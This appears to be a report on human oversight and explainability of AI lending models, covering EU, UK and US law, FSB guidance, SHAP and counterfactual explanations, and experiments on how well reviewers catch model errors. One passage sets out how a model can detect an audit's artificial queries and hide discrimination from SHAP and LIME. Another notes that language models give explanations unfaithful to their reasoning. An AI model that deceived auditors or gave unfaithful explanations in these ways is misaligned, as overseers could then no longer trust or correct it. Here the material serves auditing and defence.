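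Lenders might try to prove that their review is real by counting overrides. Near the cut-off, where 8% of the model's decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reverse 640 of 8,000. If she reversed only three, that would be good evidence that the review was a formality. In routine cases, though, a perfect reviewer would confirm 99% of the decisions, and one who approved everything unread would confirm 100%. A court or supervisor could hardly use the override rate to tell the two apart, and would need to look at the time spent per file, the information on the reviewer's screen and what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the model.

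### The AI Act: the power to override and stop

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, but not AI used to detect financial fraud. The hypothetical lender's loan model is therefore high-risk and its fraud model is not, even if the fraud model makes far more decisions. The GDPR applies to both. A listed system can sometimes avoid high-risk status if its impact is low, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but a credit model cannot because it profiles individuals.

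Article 14 is about design. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
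- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own loan model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

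Nothing in this list requires a person to confirm each output, and two other passages suggest that legislators left the requirement out on purpose. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally forbids action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, but it has no such rule for credit. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them "or assists" in making them. That wording would make little sense if such systems could never make decisions themselves.

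The Act could be read more strictly. Overseers must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which is arguably impossible if the bank has already refused the applicant within seconds. But the Act also lets overseers reverse an output, and a bank can reverse a refusal the next morning at little cost. A bad approval is harder to reverse, because the bank can't simply cancel the contract once it has paid out £8,000. For large loans, a lender may in practice need to hold the payment until a person has looked at the case, so that the person can still override the decision effectively.

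The overseer of a boosted-tree model could meet the Act's duty to understand a system's capacities and limitations by knowing which applicants the model was tested on, where its error rate rises and what a sudden jump in approvals might mean. The Act therefore doesn't rule out opaque models in lending.

None of these duties is in force yet for credit models. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted systems already in use before the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. Lenders who replace their models every year or two will not benefit from this exemption for long. Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide limit on automating a loan decision, together with ordinary banking and consumer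 rules. One of those rules, the new Consumer Credit Directive, applies from 20 November 2026 and gives borrowers a right to ask for human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing.

### Where EU law does ask for a person

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, goes further. From July 2027 banks may use automated processes and AI in these checks, but Article 76 requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These include refusing a new customer, ending the relationship with an existing one and changing how intensively the bank checks a customer. If a bank wants to close 300 accounts because a model flagged them, a person will have to be meaningfully involved in each of the 300 decisions.

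The rule covers these decisions about the customer relationship but lets machines screen transactions. A strict rule makes sense for such decisions because they are few compared with the payments a bank screens, and a person who loses her bank account may find it hard to open another.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The new articles keep Article 22's general ban only for decisions that use sensitive data.

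| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Permission with conditions |
| When a decision is solely automated | No genuine human influence, as regulators and courts interpret it | No "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision |
| Decisions using sensitive data | Banned with narrow exceptions | Banned with narrow exceptions |
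| Safeguards for the customer | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

A UK lender no longer has to show that automating a loan decision is necessary for the contract. It can rely on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, such as its legitimate interests, as long as it provides the safeguards. The applicant for the £8,000 loan can therefore receive a decision that no employee has seen, but she can ask for an employee to review it. For a high-volume lender, this is close to the position in the EU. The reform matters more for the bank with forty applications a month, which could now automate its decisions without proving that it had no alternative.

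The UK's definition of human involvement is fairly strict, because anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This is in line with the SCHUFA ruling, which UK courts may take into account but do not have to follow. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could clarify or loosen the test without a new Act.

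US federal law has no general rule against solely automated credit decisions and does not require a person to approve them. The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognises statistically sound credit scoring systems as a way to evaluate applicants. Whether a person or a model makes the decision, lenders must not discriminate, and they must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to obtain those reasons. Federal guidance on model risk covers how banks test and challenge models, not who approves individual outputs. California will give people some rights over automated decisions from January 2027, but its privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy act, which includes much of what banks hold on borrowers.

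### Approval as one option among several

International guidance follows the same pattern. In its June 2026 draft of sound practices, the Financial Stability Board asks financial institutions to implement human oversight that fits a use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft includes a non-exhaustive list of six common forms of oversight. The first is approval of all decisions, which the Board says may be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, for example when deciding a health insurance claim.

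The six forms also include oversight by exception and a stop switch. In the fourth, "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its limits. In the fifth, "AI-in-the-loop", other software monitors the system and alerts staff, who remain in control. The last, "contestability", lets customers appeal against an output. The draft gives the example of customers who suspect that bias led to an AI-enabled loan denial. The Board's lending example therefore involves an appeal after the decision, much like the safeguard in Article 22, rather than a person's approval before it.

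The draft sets stricter expectations for the quality of oversight than for its form. People need sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests that firms reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, record when staff override a model, and use those records to improve both the model and the review. People who did not design or develop a system should monitor it once it is live. For AI agents and generative AI, the draft also recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything unchanged. That advice would suit loan referrals equally well, although near-total agreement is normal where a model is nearly always right.

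A bank can also change how it oversees a model as evidence comes in. If monitoring shows that a loan model has become less accurate, the draft's options include increasing human oversight and restricting the model to lower-risk uses until the concern passes. The hypothetical lender might widen its referral band from 8–12% to 5–15% for two months while developers look for the cause. If its reviewers always had to approve every case, they would have no spare time for extra checks because they would already be busy with the 90,000 routine files.

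The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to InfoCom's Greek report on the guidance, *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final version still ties the intensity of oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* describes a firmer tone on risk, with the Board saying that more intensive human oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses and that firms should define when an agent must seek approval. This raises the standard for important models but does not make approval the default. A lender could intensify oversight by re-assessing more files each month or by lowering the loan size above which a person decides.

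The Board has reason to leave firms this room because it also sees danger in adopting AI too slowly. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final text asks institutions to recognise the risks of not adopting AI, including being less able to detect and manage cyber threats.

These practices have no legal force, so a bank can't cite them as permission to ignore the GDPR. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Board calls them a flexible framework rather than binding international standards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes a toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risk profile. The practices may still affect how supervisors work. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a law-firm commentary on the draft, predicts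 that they will, because they gather expectations that major regulators already share. If that is right, a bank that chose a form of oversight without considering the model's risk would have trouble defending the choice to its supervisor.

### Where supervisors differ

Supervisors differ in how much weight they put on human checks. In May 2026 the head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules and guidelines for EU banks, called for humans to check AI credit assessments. The same month, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

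There are good reasons for the EBA official's view. A refusal can keep someone from getting a home or a car, and a mortgage lender usually has days to decide, so it has time for a check that a card network doesn't. EU legislators also singled out credit scoring as high-risk. But "checked" could mean a signature on every case, a look at every refusal or a monthly re-assessment of a sample, and these differ greatly in cost. At ten minutes a file, the hypothetical lender would need about 120 reviewers to sign off every case, and perhaps six to re-assess a monthly sample of 5,000.

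The EBA's existing guidelines on loan origination, published in 2020, fit the looser meanings better. Under the guidelines, banks that use automated models for credit decisions should understand the models' methods, assumptions and limitations, regularly test the quality of their output, and have procedures for overriding them and escalating cases. The guidelines do not require a person to approve every automated decision. An official's remarks can indicate how supervision may change, but they don't change the guidelines.

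The argument for putting accountability first is strongest where volumes are high. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the Board's June draft as a response to the limits of human oversight, in which software increasingly monitors other software as the number of agents grows. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with a similar method, which it calls "AI as a judge", where AI assesses other AI systems. The Board's draft keeps institutions and individuals ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

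The emphasis may also reflect the tools each supervisor has. The Bank of England can act against a named senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps, so it has less need for a person to review every file to ensure that someone is accountable for the result. The EU has only recently begun to require banks across the bloc to document each senior manager's duties, and it has no equally developed personal-liability regime at EU level. A supervisor in that position could reasonably conclude that checking the decision itself protects the customer better.

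However, accountability at the top does little for an applicant if nobody re-assesses files to find the wrong decisions. That is a good reason for the human checks the EBA official demands, but not for requiring them before each decision or on all 100,000.

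## Can explanations make an opaque model understandable enough to supervise?

To judge whether a model was wrong to decline an applicant, bank staff need some idea of why it did so. They cannot get this by reading a model made of, say, 500 decision trees, so banks use explanation methods. These can expose some faults in an opaque model, which makes them useful to the people who build and test it. But they do not show whether a decision was right, and in several experiments they made people no better at spotting a model's mistakes.

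*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones. A model is interpretable if a person can understand its inner workings, and explainable if a person can give reasons for its output. A scorecard is both, while a boosted-tree model is at best explainable, and only to a degree.

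### Dividing a score among the inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's earnings fairly among members who contribute different amounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his idea to machine learning under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the team and the prediction as the earnings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that SHAP was one of the two most widely used explanation methods in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

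Suppose a model with only two inputs, debt and credit history, estimates an applicant's risk of default at 24%, so the bank declines her. To explain the estimate, software calculates what it would have been with less information about her.

| Information about the applicant | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Debt only | 16% |
| Credit history only | 12% |
| Debt and credit history | 24% |

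Her details raise the estimate by 14 percentage points, from 10% to 24%. How much of this is due to debt depends on which input comes first. If debt comes first, it adds 6 points (10% to 16%) and history adds the other 8. If history comes first, it adds 2 points (10% to 12%) and debt adds 12. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives debt (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 of the 14 points and history (8 + 2) / 2 = 5.

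For a model with n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the estimate when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i, and the second is what input i adds to that set. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample or, for tree models, uses a faster method based on the trees' structure.

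Without the information about her debt, the applicant's predicted risk would be 12%, the table's figure for credit history alone. A reviewer could easily conclude that it would be 15%, by subtracting the 9 points for debt from 24%. That subtraction fails because, in this model, the two inputs together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits the extra increase between them.

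Developers can also average the size of each input's contribution over thousands of applicants to see which inputs affect the model's scores most overall. This "global" explanation is more useful to a supervisor, while the "local" explanation of a single score is more useful to the applicant and whoever reviews her file.

### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Suppose another applicant owes £9,000 and the model puts her risk at 11%, just above the 10% cut-off. The software reruns the model with slightly altered details, searching for the smallest change that brings the estimate below 10%. It finds that the estimate would be 9.8% if she owed £7,000, so the bank can tell her that she would have been approved with £2,000 less debt.

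Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that such statements may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. An applicant can understand the sentence about her debt without knowing anything about decision trees.

However, several such statements are usually possible. Another £3,000 of income might also have been enough, or two more years in the same job. To say which change is "smallest", developers must decide how much debt is equivalent to a year of employment, and they can't get that from the model. Each statement also assumes that nothing else changes. If the applicant repays £2,000 from her savings, her account balance falls, and the model may use that too. A boosted-tree model might even decline her again at £6,000 of debt, because the lower figure changes the outputs of other trees. Developers can prevent this by requiring that the estimate never rise as debt falls.

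### How explanations can mislead

Both methods can help developers find mistakes. If an employee types an income of £26,000 as £2,600, income will probably make an unusually large contribution to the score, which gives a reviewer a reason to check it. If the applicant's postcode is one of the most influential inputs, the bank can investigate whether it stands in for ethnicity.

But the explanation describes only the model's behaviour. The 9 points for debt do not show that debt makes this applicant more likely to default, or that 24% is a good estimate. Suppose the credit reference agency still lists a loan she repaid last year. SHAP would correctly show that debt raised her score, but the decision would still be wrong because she no longer owes the money.

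Two correct explanations of the same model's decision about the same applicant can also disagree. To estimate the risk from debt alone, the software has to fill in the missing credit history from other applicants. The figures in the table draw on all applicants, but the software could instead use only those with similar debts, and when debt is missing, only those with similar histories. Because people with poor histories often owe a lot, this might give 17% for debt alone and 19% for history alone. The final estimate is still 24%, but debt now accounts for 6 points and history for 8, so the main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to credit history.

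Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four data sets, one of them about credit, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also interviewed data scientists, who had no principled way to resolve these conflicts and often chose the method they preferred.

It is hard to tell which explanation method is right because nobody knows the true contribution of each input in an opaque model. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2025), in *Should We Trust the Credit Decisions Provided by Machine Learning Models?*, addressed this by generating artificial loan data in which they chose which inputs affected default. They trained models on the data and checked whether the explanations identified those inputs. SHAP did so better than permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much accuracy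 falls, but the results varied considerably with the data and the model. A bank therefore can't assume that a method that did well on one loan model will do well on another.

FinRegLab, a US research centre, and researchers at Stanford tested commercial tools from seven companies in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some reliably identified inputs that had contributed to refusals, but none was best for every purpose. These results are fairly encouraging for banks, provided they test a tool before relying on it.

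A dishonest lender could also manipulate the explanations. SHAP and LIME, another popular method, both run the model on artificial applicants whose details are altered or mixed, and who often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that detected the difference. On a German credit data set, their model decided real applications by gender but switched to a harmless rule for the artificial ones, so the explanations could point to the harmless input. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP. A supervisor could have caught it without any explanation by comparing the decisions for men and women with otherwise identical real applications.

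Fraud of this kind is probably rare, but a bank can give a convenient explanation without cheating. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) points out that the company giving an explanation and the person receiving it often have opposing interests. If several explanations are defensible, the bank can choose the one that a declined applicant is least likely to challenge. A supervisor can make this harder by requiring the bank to commit to an explanation method and its settings in advance.

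### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An accurate explanation could still be of little use to the person reading it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's formula and weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The models behaved the same way, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented them.

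Participants who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting what the model would do. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who saw a formula were worse at correcting large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with an unusual layout. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. If so, a bank might help its reviewers more by flagging an unusual application than by displaying every weight.

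Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, asked about 1,600 people to judge whether reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. They chose an AI system about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the system's answer and its level of confidence, and others also saw an explanation. People generally did better with the system than without it, but the explanations did not improve their performance further and made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

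He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found a similar problem with loan applications. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, participants decided whether to approve loans with advice from a model, and some could explore explanations on a dashboard or by asking a chatbot questions. Those who used the chatbot understood the model better and trusted it more than those who used the dashboard. Both groups relied on the model too much, and a more fluent chatbot made this worse. The researchers suggest that explanations can make people think they understand a model better than they do.

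Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did reduce overreliance when the mazes were hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall.

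This helps explain the other results. "Debt: 9 points" gives a loan reviewer nothing to check, unlike the path through the maze. "The £4,000 loan in this calculation was marked as settled on 3 March" would let her find the error in a minute, but that information comes from the applicant's file, not from SHAP. Most participants in these studies were not trained underwriters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a bank. Still, a bank that wants to rely on explanations to catch errors should first test whether they help its own staff.

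### The case for a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that banks and others should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If a simpler model used as the explanation matches the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%. For the hypothetical lender, that would mean 10,000 misleading explanations a month.

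That criticism applies most strongly to methods that imitate the whole model with a simpler one. Exact Shapley values, by contrast, add up to the real score for every applicant. But Rudin also objects that explanations often leave out too much. This applies to SHAP too, because a list of contributions doesn't show how the inputs combined to produce the score.

Her most disputed claim is that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. She argues that when the data consists of meaningful, well-organised inputs, such as income and missed payments, many different models usually predict about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. She would forbid an opaque model in a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone selling an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable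 one would be.

Interpretable models have improved since the points-based scorecard. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. It might award most of the points for time in the same job in the first two years and almost none after the sixth, whereas a scorecard might give everyone 25 points for five years. A reviewer can print every curve and question any that looks odd. Some versions also score a few pairs of inputs together, and a reviewer can inspect each pair as a grid.

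The evidence from credit gives Rudin partial support. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition to explain opaque models using data on about 10,000 home-equity credit lines. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes how Rudin's team found that an opaque model offered no real gain in accuracy and submitted an interpretable one instead. In *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2022) used small decision trees to find useful rules, then put those rules into an ordinary statistical scoring formula. The formula was about as accurate as a random forest, an opaque method that combines many large trees.

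Other evidence is less favourable to simple models. Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015). They found that several complex methods predicted default better than logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess studied how a regulator should control a lender whose aims differ from its own. In their consumer-lending data, complex models did better than simple, fully transparent ones, provided that the regulator used explanation tools aimed at a particular harm, such as unequal treatment of racial groups.

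These results conflict less than they seem to. Scorecards are not the most accurate interpretable models, so an opaque model that beats one may have little or no advantage over a good additive model. A bank can find out by building both and comparing them. One large bank in the Financial Stability Board's June draft expected a machine-learning model to improve its trading business, but the new model did not consistently outperform the existing one in tests.

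Even a small loss of accuracy matters at high volumes. If an interpretable model got 2.1% of the hypothetical lender's decisions wrong instead of 1.94%, it would make 160 more errors a month. But if developers could read the model and remove a fault that caused 300 errors, the lender and its customers would be better off. For a product like the £8,000 loan, the lender should build the interpretable model first and require evidence of a clear gain before replacing it. Accepting an opaque model for a smaller gain is more reasonable in fraud detection, where patterns change quickly and staff can usually reverse a blocked payment the same day.

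The apartment experiment shows that laypeople may not benefit from seeing a formula, but it doesn't refute Rudin. Developers and the independent experts who test a model probably gain the most from its being interpretable, since they can spend weeks on it rather than a few minutes on each case.

### What supervisors accept instead of a full explanation

Supervisors have not banned opaque models, but their guidance on model risk often assumes that someone in the bank can explain how a model works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this assumption in rules on documentation, independent testing and board oversight, even where "explainability" does not appear. They also note that many guidelines require more checks for complex models in important uses, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it.

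A review of national guidelines found different approaches to vendors' models, which banks often can't examine in full. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider a model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to test a vendor's model using the best information available. The UAE's rule protects banks from vendors' secrecy but, read literally, could exclude most large AI models. Japan's approach lets banks use these models but gives vendors less reason to disclose more about them.

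Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could waive part of the explainability standard for a model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, if it falls only slightly short of the standard and its use is not too risky. In return, the bank would frequently test whether the model's results stay stable, monitor its output, strengthen human oversight and set automatic limits that halt it in extreme conditions. The bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if faults appeared. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest allowing the models only for certain types of loan or setting a stricter minimum on the result, to limit how far an error could reduce the bank's capital. These proposals are their own views and do not have the force of rules.

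The Financial Stability Board takes a similar position in its June draft. It accepts that better predictions may justify less explainable AI in some fraud detection, but says greater explainability may be warranted when a bank relies heavily on AI for credit decisions. It also advises firms not to depend on a single explanation method. For cases where explainability remains limited, it lists compensating controls, which reduce the risk from an opaque model without making the model clearer. The hypothetical lender could apply them as follows.

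| Compensating control | Possible use with the loan model |
|---|---|
| Stricter limits on use | Let the model decide alone only on loans up to £10,000 |
| Benchmark or challenger model | Score the same applications with an interpretable model and investigate large differences |
| Sensitivity and stress tests | Raise every applicant's debt by 10% and look for estimates that fall |
| Stronger data governance | Check recorded debts against lenders' latest reports |
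| More validation and testing | Test accuracy separately for groups such as self-employed applicants |
| More human oversight | Re-assess more files in the months after launch |

If these controls can't bring the risk within a firm's own limits, the draft has the firm consider alternatives, including a more explainable model or one without AI, "even if performance is inferior". The firm still decides whether to switch. For loans, a stricter rule requiring the switch would be better, because the lender has already concluded that the risk is more than it is willing to accept, and higher average accuracy is a poor reason to ignore its own limit.

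InfoCom reports that under the final version of October 2026, firms should still choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or consider compensating controls. The FCA's good practices from the same month are broader and, according to the National Law Review, include proportionate controls to ensure that firms can explain decisions.

An example in the Financial Stability Board's draft shows how a retail lender might combine the controls. Its machine-learning model uses hundreds of inputs and performs somewhat better than the old one, but staff can't fully assess whether its logic is sound. Before launch, the lender's consumer-law experts examine the inputs and results, and the lender drops some inputs correlated with characteristics it can't legally use. It sets higher performance standards, monitors the model closely and uses explanation methods while recognising their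 limits. It also keeps running the old model alongside the new one to compare results.

Dropping correlated inputs does not guarantee fairness, because a boosted-tree model can often reconstruct the same information from combinations of the remaining inputs. The lender would still have to compare results across groups. Running the old model in parallel is a stronger control, because staff can review the files where the two scores differ widely, even if neither score comes with a good explanation.

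Large language models are harder still, because they can produce convincing explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. In another of the draft's examples, an insurer using one to help process claims therefore gives only some of its staff access, has qualified employees check the output before anyone uses it, and sends none of it directly to customers.

Supervisors may eventually be able to do more of the testing themselves. The Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia on Project Noor, a prototype meant to give supervisors their own tools for examining banks' models. An independent tool would make it harder for a bank to select a flattering explanation, but supervisors would still need to test the tool on cases with known answers.

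Human oversight is the least certain of the compensating controls. Extra reviewers who see a score and a list of SHAP values may correct few errors unless the bank also gives them something to check the score against, such as verified documents or a second model's score.

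## How well do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many of a model's errors and reverse many of its correct decisions. When the model is more accurate than the reviewers, the two together usually do worse than the model alone. Reviewers can improve on the model when they have relevant information that it doesn't, and some of the best field evidence for this comes from lending.

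Automation bias can lead a reviewer to confirm a wrong decision, and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, can lead her to reverse a right one. A bank has to count both errors, because a reviewer who corrects 40 wrong loan decisions a month but reverses 60 right ones has made the results worse.

### Lending experiments with lay people and professionals

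For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some predicted whether borrowers would default, and others predicted whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would miss their court date or be arrested again. The researchers gave them advice from a gradient-boosted model, presented in several ways.

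Green and Chen judged the results by three principles, which the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) labels accuracy, reliability and fairness. People should predict better with the model than without it, know how good the model is and rely on it accordingly, and use it without racial or gender bias. The participants consistently met only the accuracy principle. They could not tell how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the model less when it performed worse. In a companion experiment on defendants, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants who saw the model's predictions did worse than the model. Using it also raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

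These participants had no training in lending, but their failure to judge the model's reliability matters for any review team, because a reviewer who can't tell when a model is likely to be wrong doesn't know which files to check most closely.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The 705 bankers saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier played a game in which they received a small sum, saw it triple and decided how much to send back. Each banker earned whatever one of the chosen applicants had returned, so only a few euros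 were at stake.

About a third of the bankers decided alone. The others saw grades from a random forest model, either a "generic" version that used gender and nationality or a "fair" version that left them out. The researchers told these bankers which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

In both professions, participants were no more likely to follow the fair version of the model than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

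However, the model still passed on its bias to participants. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic version, which favoured men, discriminated against women. The fair version removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with a model as without one, so reviewers added their own bias to the model's. In a summary of the work, EU Policy Lab (2025), a team at the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

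The experiment is good evidence about bias but weaker evidence about whether reviewers catch individual errors. Participants saw the same few facts as the model, such as age, income and education, and had no documents to check. Returning money in a game also depends on generosity, which has little to do with whether someone can afford an £8,000 loan.

### When lenders know more than the model

A field experiment with real credit had a more favourable result. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a working paper published in a journal in 2020, studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network (a model built from layers of simple calculations) scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider that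 let them raise or lower the recommended limit if they had private information about the customer.

Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. A "default" here was a bill up to 30 days late, much milder than the three missed payments in the earlier loan example. But the probability that a debt would go to a collection agency also fell more for suppliers with the slider.

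The gain came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, which the model had little data on. For listed companies, and for private ones with a social media presence, the slider made no measurable difference. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made payment performance worse. Orders also rose more for suppliers with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales.

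The results warrant caution because the study was short, the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and one of them sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less and had no model-only group. Still, it used random assignment and real debts, as few studies of human review have.

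How far the result applies to a bank depends on what its staff know. A supplier hears from its customers every month and may know that a late payer has just won a large contract. An underwriter reviewing a loan request sent through a banking app usually has the same data as the model and has never spoken to the applicant.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this distinction with evidence from a Chinese small-business lender, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, such as a credible explanation for a lawsuit or a gap in cash flow. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. According to slides on the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the lender relied on people alone from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone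 from 2021 to mid-2023, and then brought loan officers back. Business conditions or the lender's strategy may also have changed, so their return doesn't prove that AI alone had failed.

Lenders seldom publish how often staff override a model or how the overridden loans perform. Costello and colleagues cite two studies of discretion in general, which disagree. Degryse and colleagues (2013) found that discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could, while Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2011) found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from others. Both studies appeared before machine learning was common in lending.

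People may not be the best judges of the hardest cases. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the algorithm on riskier and more complex ones. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, takes a different view, arguing from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

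That experiment compared underwriters with an algorithm and did not test people reviewing an algorithm's decisions. Even so, it suggests that a case that is hard for a model can be even harder for a person. The hypothetical lender should not assume that an underwriter will improve decisions on its 2,000 unusual or large cases just because the model gets a fifth of them wrong. The underwriter needs time and extra information, for example from verified accounts or a call to the applicant.

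### People, models and the two together

Much research asks whether people decide better with a model than without one. A bank that already has a model needs to know whether adding a person improves on the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare results across different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

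g = J · (M_together − M_better) / s

Here M_together is the average result of people working with AI, M_better is the average result of whichever did better alone, people or AI, s is the standard deviation (how widely individual results vary), and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. A negative g means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

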